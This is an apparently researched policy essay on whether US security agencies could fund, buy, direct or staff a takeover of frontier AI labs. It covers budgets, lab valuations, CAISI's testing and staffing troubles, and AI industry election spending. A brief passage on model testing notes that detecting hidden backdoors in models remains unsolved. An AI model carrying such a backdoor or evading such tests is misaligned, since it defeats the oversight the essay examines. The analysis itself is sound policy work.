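No agency paid for the atomic bomb or the Moon landings out of its existing budget. Congress voted new money, so it is fairer to ask what an effort of the same relative size would get today. Aschenbrenner puts both programmes at about 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years. The Senate committee says its recommended defence budget comes to 3.22 percent of GDP, from which one can work out the size of the economy:

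- GDP: $1.0727 trillion ÷ 0.0322 ≈ $33.3 trillion
- A peak year at 0.4 percent: $33.3 trillion × 0.004 ≈ $133 billion

That is less than a sixth of what the five companies are spending. Each of the four cloud companies plans to spend more than that by itself, though Meta only slightly more. NASA's whole budget in the mid-1960s, not just the Moon programme, was closer to 0.7 percent of GDP. The same share of GDP today would be about $233 billion, slightly more than Amazon's spending.

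Private companies spend heavily on AI, whereas in 1942 there was no private atomic industry to outspend the Army. A new state lab with a budget like the Manhattan Project's would start with about as much funding as Meta but no data centres, and Meta has found it hard to reach the frontier by spending.

Governments could spend more than they did on past projects, however. The Senate committee complains that defence spending of 3.22 percent of GDP is well below the Cold War average, and notes that the president wants NATO allies to spend 5 percent. If the United States met that target, the extra 1.78 percent of GDP would add about $593 billion a year, or 72 percent of the five companies' capital expenditure. Matching all of their capital expenditure would take about 2.5 percent of GDP. That would be an enormous peacetime programme, but countries have spent far more on wars.

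An agency's budget shows only what Congress chose to spend in a year when nobody in charge was planning a takeover. Even without an emergency, the committee says it put $92 billion more than the administration's regular request into munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities. Some of this increase is relabelling, since the administration had asked for nearly $69 billion of the bill's money as one-time spending. Sceptics are right that no agency could pay for a frontier project out of its own budget, but Aschenbrenner never expected one to do so.

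### The price of the labs

If the government bought an existing lab, it would not have to build its own, but the labs have become much more expensive since Cheng and Katzke called a purchase the more plausible kind of nationalization.

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market listing ever. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. At that price, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) values it at $1.3 trillion. These valuations imply about 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares, respectively. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and investors have a right to but do not yet hold. A government that wanted the whole company would have to settle those claims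 too, so the larger count is more appropriate here.

By December 3 the price had reached $122.14, which made Anthropic worth nearly $2.2 trillion according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). OpenAI has not listed its shares, but in October it cut the valuation it was seeking from investors to $1.25 trillion, as reported by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. So:

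- Anthropic and OpenAI together: $2.2 trillion + $1.25 trillion = $3.45 trillion
- The same with the smaller share count for Anthropic: about $2.9 trillion

At the higher figure, the two labs would cost more than three years of the Pentagon's budget, or about 30 years of both intelligence programmes' combined budgets. They would also cost more than Nvidia was worth when Cheng and Katzke called buying it implausible. Adding SpaceX to get xAI would bring the total to about $5.4 trillion. Google's AI lab has no share price of its own, so the government would have to buy the parent company or make it sell the lab.

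A government might be able to control Anthropic for less than the price of the whole company. Half the shares would cost half as much, but Anthropic has more than one class of share, so half the stock may not carry half the votes. The public offering covered only about 6 percent of the company, and the owners of the rest might not sell at the market price. A compulsory purchase would force them to sell, and the courts would probably decide what they were owed.

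Still, $3.45 trillion is roughly a tenth of GDP. Congress approved about that share for Covid in 2020, so a frightened Congress could do it again. The vote would be much harder, though, because the Covid money went to households and businesses all over the country, while this money would go to the shareholders of two companies in San Francisco, some of whom are already very rich. In return, the government would at least own assets it could sell later.

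### Why control costs less than ownership

All of these calculations assume that an agency would have to match, rebuild or buy the industry. It would not need to do any of these to direct a lab, because the companies already own or rent the computers. Much of the $828 billion also pays for machines that the companies rent to ordinary business customers, and an agency that cared only about the most advanced models could ignore most of those machines.

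The running costs of a single lab are a better guide. EconoTimes reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion, while OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an operating loss 24 times Anthropic's. Even if OpenAI lost as much as it took in, Anthropic's loss would have been only about $400 million. Anthropic's costs must therefore have been about $17.4 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year at that rate. That is about 6.5 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and Anthropic's customers paid nearly all of it. EconoTimes warns that the two companies' accounts are not strictly comparable, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

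An agency that took over a lab like this and let it keep selling would take on its income as well as its costs. If the agency restricted or ended sales to keep the work secret, taxpayers would have to replace the lost income, minus whatever the agency saved by serving fewer customers. This is a real difficulty for Aschenbrenner's picture of researchers moving to a secure site.

Smaller interventions cost much less. If the Pentagon ordered a lab to devote a tenth of its work (an arbitrary share) to military models and paid a tenth of its costs, it would spend about $7 billion a year. That is less than the $9.4 billion that the Senate bill gives in regular funding to Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. Such an order would fall short of a takeover because it would leave the company's main research alone. If the Pentagon directed all the lab's work, a fair price might approach the lab's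 full annual costs of $70 billion, plus compensation for lost business. Congress could afford that for one lab even in peacetime.

The government can also offer labs things other than money. A permit, for example, costs the Treasury almost nothing but is worth a lot to a company waiting for electricity. Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs* describes a swap in which labs would give the government shares in return for federal land, faster energy permits, access to the power grid and security clearances. The source is weak, an investor's newsletter written with the help of Google's Gemini, and the government in its scheme would be a passive partner with no role in running the labs. But the government could also offer these benefits in return for some control over what labs do.

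The spending race has made companies more open to such offers, because those that have to borrow to build are less able to turn down a large, reliable customer. By Fitzgerald's count, the four cloud companies' free cash flow (the cash left from their operations after capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

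The best financial argument against a takeover concerns the stock market rather than budgets. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on October 30, 2026, partly because investors were worried about AI spending. A handful of technology stocks make up an outsized share of the American market. "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia," Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez. He was talking about AI investments that fail to pay off, but a hostile takeover could frighten investors just as badly. Millions of voters would see their retirement savings fall, and a president would presumably worry about that more than about the purchase price. The argument applies to any takeover that investors fear, including one that leaves the shares in private hands. It is much weaker if the government gains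 control through contracts, because investors generally like large government contracts.

### If the market rejected the labs

The price barrier would fall if share prices did. Schneier and Sanders based their August 2026 proposal on that possibility. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may never make enough money to satisfy shareholders. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones behave much alike, and competitors a few months behind give similar models away. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both and split each in two. Public research institutions like the national laboratories would develop the models. The computers that run the models would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Investors and executives would get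 no golden parachute, and researchers would move to civil service pay or leave.

So far the market has been erratic. OpenAI cut its autumn fundraising target from about $30 billion to $20 billion, and some investors reduced their share, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Anthropic sought a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion in its listing, well below the $1.5 trillion discussed earlier, according to Sorace (2026) in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*. Its shares then rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week, which, on the larger share count, added half a trillion dollars to the price of nationalizing the company. Schneier and Sanders may yet be right, but if the market is read as a forecast, it pointed the other way in early December 2026.

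Even if both labs lost 90 percent of their value, buying them would cost about $345 billion. Congress could pay that in an emergency, but no agency could do so alone, because it is three times the annual budget of the two intelligence programmes. A lab whose shares have collapsed is also probably losing money, and its new owner would have to cover those losses every year, along with any contracts for computing power that the lab could not cancel.

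The reason the shares fell also matters. If Schneier and Sanders are right that the models have become commodities, a security agency would gain little by owning the companies that make them. The sceptics' case is weaker if a lab still has the best model but cannot pay its bills. The Pentagon would then have a strong motive to buy the lab, the price would be low, and the lab would be desperate for help.

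One commenter on Schneier's blog replied that if the companies fail, somebody will buy the pieces and the government need not step in. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are obvious candidates. They were among the seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, and they are unlikely to want to lose a good customer. But a crash in AI stocks would hit these buyers too, after they had already spent most of their spare cash on data centres. A private rescue seems the likelier outcome if one lab fails because of its own mistakes, but it is much less certain if the whole sector is in trouble.

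Even a government rescue wouldn't have to put a security agency in charge. Schneier and Sanders want democratic oversight by Congress and open, transparent models, which is nearly the opposite of what the NSA would want. But they may worry too little about how long that arrangement would last. They take the national laboratories as their example, and several of those design nuclear weapons. A government that already owned a frontier lab could also move it to another department far more easily than it could seize a private one.

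### Which kinds of control are expensive

The cost of control depends on how much of the work the government wants to do itself. The figures in the table are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the single-lab figures are for Anthropic.

| Kind of control | What the government pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers and secure computers | Small, since developers can give early access voluntarily |
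| Gatekeeping | Testers and lawyers | Small for the government; the companies bear the cost of delay |
| Direction of one lab | Contracts or compensation | Up to about $70 billion a year, plus lost business |
| Operation of one existing lab | Running costs, less any sales, plus compensation to the owners | Up to about $70 billion a year, and up to $2.2 trillion more if it buys the company |
| Operation of a new state lab | Chips, data centres, power and staff | $133 billion in a peak year at Manhattan Project scale, several times that to match the industry |

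The gap between private spending and government budgets is a strong argument against agencies building a new lab to outspend the industry, or buying the leading labs at prices near their current ones. It is a fair argument against agencies running a lab in secret, without customers. It is a weak argument against agencies directing the labs, which would be enough for a takeover, and it does almost nothing to rule out gatekeeping.

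The US government could also operate a company without buying it. If it took temporary control of an AI lab on the terms it gave the railroads in 1917, it would pay the owners rent instead of the value of the company. The owners would sue for more, but only after the takeover, and the court might not decide what they were owed until the government had already got what it wanted.

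## Government staffing, pay and technical skill

Sceptics doubt that security agencies would know what to tell a lab to do, and without that knowledge temporary control of the lab would be of little use to them. But most of the public evidence comes from one small office that tests models, and testing takes different skills from development. Testing means finding out what a model can do. Judging a release means deciding whether those abilities are too dangerous to put on sale, which is partly a political question. Running development means choosing what to train next, then getting hundreds of researchers and an enormous number of chips to produce it. A government could be able to test AI but not to run its development, just as the federal road safety agency crash-tests cars without knowing how to run a car factory.

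### Testing models

The office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That count seems to include tests done after release, but some covered leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see everything a model can do. CAISI can also draw on experts from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health through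 a group described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Testing models well is hard. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) says a model's results depend increasingly on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. How to test for hidden backdoors is still an open research problem. CAISI seems to have people who can do this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

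Congress has kept CAISI small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings that to about $15 million. NIST (2026) told its advisers that the administration had asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the right figure was, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI may hire.

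IFP estimated that the tasks the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI would cost $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for a full one. The larger sum is about the price of one F-35 fighter, and less than a thousandth of what the two intelligence programmes get. CAISI's small budget is therefore poor evidence that the government can't build technical capacity, and mostly reflects how little politicians cared about testing before Mythos appeared.

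### Pay and departures

Pay is harder to fix than budgets. The maximum salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and IFP allows about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would cover 28 people and leave little for computers. At least one of the pay packages that Meta offered to researchers at rival labs is worth more than CAISI's annual appropriation.

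Few researchers get offers like that, but ordinary testers can also earn more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that this makes them especially hard to recruit. He suggested bringing talented people in for tours of duty. That makes sense for testing, where somebody can do useful work in a year or two. It would suit a development programme less well, because the people who know why the last model worked would keep leaving.

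Officials have ways around the pay scale. NIST can pay senior scientists above the usual cap, and its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to come as guest researchers. The June executive order also directed the federal personnel office to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the US Tech Force, a government programme for recruiting technologists. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an August 1 deadline for this but no hiring target. The directive is better evidence that the government lacks specialists than that it will find them. Even a successful recruiting drive would bring in people who defend networks, few of whom know how to train a frontier model.

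Pay does not explain the most prominent departures, though. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

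Other offices have also had upheavals. In the table, the facts about CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks) and the NSA come from the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026), and the figures for Kratsios's office come from the House Science Committee (2026).

| Office | Staff and money | Changes since January 2025 | Part in testing |
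|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Two directors gone within four months | Runs unclassified tests |
| CISA | White House proposes a further $700 million cut | Lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials | Helps to build the classified test |
| NSA | Secret | Mostly escaped steep cuts, but lost leaders in a political purge in 2025 | Helps to build the classified test and decides which models meet the threshold |
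| White House science office | $8 million and about 33 staff | Grew from 24 staff | Due to oversee three senior CAISI officials |

Burns's appointment counts against the claim that the government simply can't attract people from the labs. He was willing to run its testing office, and the government removed him. A different president, or the same one after a bad enough scare, could stop such removals much faster than Congress could rewrite the pay scale. But researchers remember how officials treated their colleagues, so some of the damage to recruitment would outlast the policy.

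The NSA's record matters most for a takeover and is the hardest to assess, because its workforce and most of its work are secret. It could have several hundred people who understand frontier models, or a dozen. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that sued for them. Sceptics who infer from CAISI's troubles that the whole government is short of skill are relying on evidence from the Commerce Department, which may not apply to intelligence agencies.

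### Who tests, and who may publish

In May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over which of them should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Trump's June executive order mostly settled this in the spy agencies' favour. It put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the classified test of models' hacking ability, with Commerce only consulted. Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

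The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relied on existing appropriations, which left it unclear how agencies would pay for their new duties. The Treasury, for example, had not specifically asked for 2027 funds for the clearinghouse it must set up to share information about AI-related security flaws. It was also unclear which bodies should do the technical work, such as building the test, and what resources that work would need. The Treasury knew a good deal about bank security but had no obvious experience of testing AI models.

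A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the report named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings with other agencies, so the loss fell mainly on outside researchers, who no longer had the main public check on what officials knew.

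Republicans objected too. In a letter of June 26 published by Senator Budd's office (2026), Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish again as far as possible, noting that its public reports had exposed security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. CAISI did release one report during the halt, on July 17, about another Chinese model (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Officials may mainly have wanted to keep quiet about American models. But in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

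By October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The reason was what a White House official called coordination problems with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Kratsios's office has 33 staff and no room for a testing laboratory, so the move looks more like an attempt to bring advisers closer to decision-makers. Some critics fear it will let politics shape the findings, while others hope it will bring the office more money and attention.

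An administration that took months to decide who should test models would probably struggle to manage a lab. But the security agencies gained influence throughout. The NSA got the decisive role in the classified test, and in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. The quarrels may have been a disorderly start to more centralized control. If so, they are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they appear.

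### Judging a release

Testing has had little influence on the government's decisions about releases. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the June order that restricted access to it, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar. Nobody in the government or at the labs is legally required to take CAISI's findings into account.

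A better-staffed government would still find these decisions difficult. Agency testers and developers can disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and the Brennan Center could not tell what would happen if they still disagreed when the 30-day window closed. There is also no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it.

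The staffing argument gives almost no reason to think the government won't act as a gatekeeper for AI releases. Officials can block a release without technical expertise, as long as they have the legal power and the company obeys. Without that expertise, though, they are likely to make bad decisions about which releases to block.

### Running a lab

The argument is much stronger against an agency that tries to run development with its own staff. No US agency is known to have trained a frontier model, and CAISI's 40 evaluations would not have taught its staff how, because they study models that others have already made. If jhallard is right that labs have no fixed recipe, reading about the labs' methods would not teach them either. On the public evidence, an agency that lost most of a lab's researchers could not replace them from the civil service.

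An agency that directs a lab leaves its researchers on the company's payroll, where the federal pay scale doesn't apply. It could probably also keep them on that payroll if it operated the lab through a government-owned corporation, like the one that ran Smith & Wesson. Officials would then need enough skill to write sensible orders and check whether the lab had carried them out.

Writing orders for a lab is easier than checking whether the lab has followed them. CAISI already has some of the skills needed for checking, because a tester who can measure a model's hacking ability can also tell whether a lab has built the hacking model that the Pentagon ordered. Finding out why a lab has failed is harder. A team that disliked its orders could work slowly and blame the results on bad luck, and an official who had never run such experiments might not be able to tell. Government direction would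 probably work badly without a few dozen experts inside the agency, but the government could hire that many.

### Where else the skill could come from

Contractors already do some of the work. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI in chemistry, which it built through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon also appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are private institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, technical staff and existing Pentagon contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

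That answers most of the argument about testing. It answers less of the argument about release decisions, which the proposal would leave to officials with security clearances, and almost none of the argument about development. The centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies, but the only contractors that have recently trained frontier models are the frontier labs.

Engineers from the labs reportedly work inside the NSA already. They can help an agency use a model on secret data, and officials who work beside them every day will learn things they would not learn from briefings. This is a serious reply to the sceptics, because the Army built the bomb in a similar way, relying on DuPont's engineers for work it could not do itself. But the arrangement depends on consent, since a company can withdraw its engineers if it falls out with the agency, and the engineers can resign.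 It therefore shows that an agency can get expert help from a friendly lab, but is little evidence of what would happen with a lab that was resisting a takeover.

Britain offers the best evidence that a government can hire its own specialists. By Transformer's count, its AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The companies' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none attributed to CAISI. The British institute also has ties to the security world, since a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, became its interim director in September 2025.

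The institute adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries, and its 2025 job advertisements offered up to £145,000. That is special pay by British standards, but at about $190,000 it is roughly the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale. So Britain probably did not attract its specialists by paying more than Washington can. A larger budget and steadier political support are more likely explanations, although CAISI has to compete more directly with San Francisco salaries. The institute is strong evidence that governments can test frontier models, but it doesn't build them and has no power to block a release, so it doesn't show whether a government could run a frontier lab.

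The reply that could strengthen the most is that AI agents will do the work that agencies can't hire people to do. Official claims are modest so far. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, predicts that analysts will soon use AI to compare scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks it can take them now. That would free up analysts, but few of them are AI researchers, and sorting intercepted messages is very different from designing a training run.

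If agents become good enough to do most of a lab's research, an agency could manage with far fewer experts, and jhallard's point about the knowledge in a few people's heads would be much weaker. But the agency might not be able to buy the best agents. CAISI has tested leading models that remained unreleased, so a lab can be using better agents to develop its next model than it sells to anyone, including the NSA. An agency that built a rival lab with the agents on sale would start behind, while one that took over the existing lab would get the unreleased agents too. Progress in AI could therefore weaken the staffing argument in the case where it is strongest, that of an agency running an existing lab.

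## Campaign money, lobbying and public opinion

Even an agency with plenty of skilled people would need politicians to give it the power and money to take over a lab. The AI industry could try to prevent this by campaigning against members of Congress who want a takeover, lobbying undecided members, appealing directly to the president, or drafting the bills that set out what officials may do.

Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one, which favours the sceptics. Merging the labs at a cost of trillions would take a vote in Congress, where a minority of senators can hold up most bills. Ordering a single lab to put Pentagon work first might take no new vote, because the president could try to use the Defense Production Act. Influence in Congress therefore protects the industry better against an expensive takeover than against an order of this kind. To prevent such an order, the industry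 mostly needs the president's support.

Business groups in the railroad case and software firms in the encryption case had more luck ending government control than preventing it.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but must work independently of them. There are two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Its biggest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

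| Network | Pledged or claimed | Raised by its super PACs | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Around $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | About $76 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | $80 million by June 2026 | About $30 million by the end of September 2026 | $26.4 million |

Most of Leading the Future's first $100 million must have been promises, because the only large gifts recorded that month were $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the total raised since then at $80.8 million. About $5 million of that looks like a transfer within the network, because the total includes $5.5 million raised by the Democratic arm, while Transformer's *Think Big* lists only one outside donor to that arm, who gave $500,000. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI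 Super PACs*, gives a total of $125 million, which may count the venture firm's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under its founders'. The network ended the election with just over $20 million left.

Public First is harder to audit. Its parent, a non-profit called Public First Action, does not have to name its donors, and the $80 million is its own figure, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only the money that reaches its super PACs appears in federal filings. By December 1, the Democratic super PAC had spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and the Republican one had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

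Anthropic, usually described as the network's main funder, is its largest known donor, with $40 million in gifts to Public First Action. But it had given only $20 million when the group claimed to have raised $80 million. Anthropic also barred the use of that first gift to "influence federal elections", according to a condition quoted in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Other donors must therefore have paid for the campaigning. Some are Anthropic employees who gave directly, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, but most are anonymous.

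### What the money bought

The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, more than half of what it spent on all candidates. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

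After that the networks became cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table shows how the networks' candidates did in five of the closest November races, using votes reported by Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

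| Race | Candidate and backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), Leading the Future | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Public First | $263,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Leading the Future | $310,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican), Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
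| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican), Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), Leading the Future | $509,000 in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |

In South Carolina the money may have backfired. About half of it came from a new committee to help candidates who favour data centres, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

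Still, these results are poor evidence that the money has no effect. All four losers in the table were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Some of the candidates would probably have lost anyway. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans and none of it opposed them, so the new majority has little reason to be grateful.

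A high win rate would have been poor evidence too. A super PAC that backs the favourites in 80 safe races and picks a side in 20 toss-ups will win about 90 of the 100 even if its money changes nothing. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found roughly this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. In Texas, Leading the Future spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who won a crowded Republican primary without a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that this takes more than half the vote, so the race was not close.

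Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and for another that called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees ran similar ads. Voters who chose these candidates gave them no mandate on AI, although the candidates know who paid for the ads.

The networks' spending may work mainly by frightening legislators. A legislator who watched Bores face $8 million of attacks could decide to leave AI alone, and a tally of wins and losses would not show that decision. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from this fear and that its losses in November have weakened that leverage. Leading the Future presumably has the same problem, since its biggest bet of the autumn failed.

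### Lobbying and access to the White House

The companies also employ lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million (*KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, less than Anthropic (The Next Web (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

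These are small sums for such companies. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3.53 million in less than half an hour. If the government threatened to seize a lab, its owners could afford to spend a hundred times as much to prevent it, so the 2026 totals probably understate the resistance a takeover would meet.

However, lobbying did not stop the government from restricting Anthropic's newest models in June. The company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total at the time. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, among others. These contacts may have helped the company get the restriction lifted.

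Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces $42 million from AI industry sources to President Donald Trump in this election cycle, more than Leading the Future spent on all 50 of its races. Much of that is probably the $25 million that the Brockmans gave to his political action committee. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* adds that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom, and that some companies hired people close to the administration. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary.

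This access appears to affect policy. The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of Trump's AI Action Plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points, and David Sacks helped change the June executive order. But the administration already wanted less regulation when it took office, so it would have agreed with the industry on some points without the donations.

Access to the president could also make a takeover easier. A former Army Secretary can explain the wishes of OpenAI and the Pentagon to each other. Companies that talk to officials every week may decide to bargain with them instead of resisting, as OpenAI did when it offered shares to the government. A company with allies in the White House might welcome government action against a competitor, though the donation records don't show that any company has asked for it.

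### What the industry was lobbying about

Most of this effort had little to do with security agencies. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Both sides also spent money on state elections (Chenoweth (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). In Florida, where state AI rules were in dispute, Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor, according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic said it gave its first $20 million partly to oppose federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards to replace them.

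Anthropic's lobbyists worked on subjects closer to national security, including export controls and cybersecurity, but winning an argument about which chips China may buy is very different from persuading the Pentagon to leave a lab alone.

If Leading the Future got everything it wanted, a takeover might become slightly easier, because a national rulebook that overrides state laws would concentrate authority over AI in Washington. The industry expects a friendly government to use that authority lightly, but a later government, or the same one after a scare, would have the same authority and might use it more heavily.

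### A company drafts its own limits

A clearer attempt to limit federal power became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required the organizations that evaluate models to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws.

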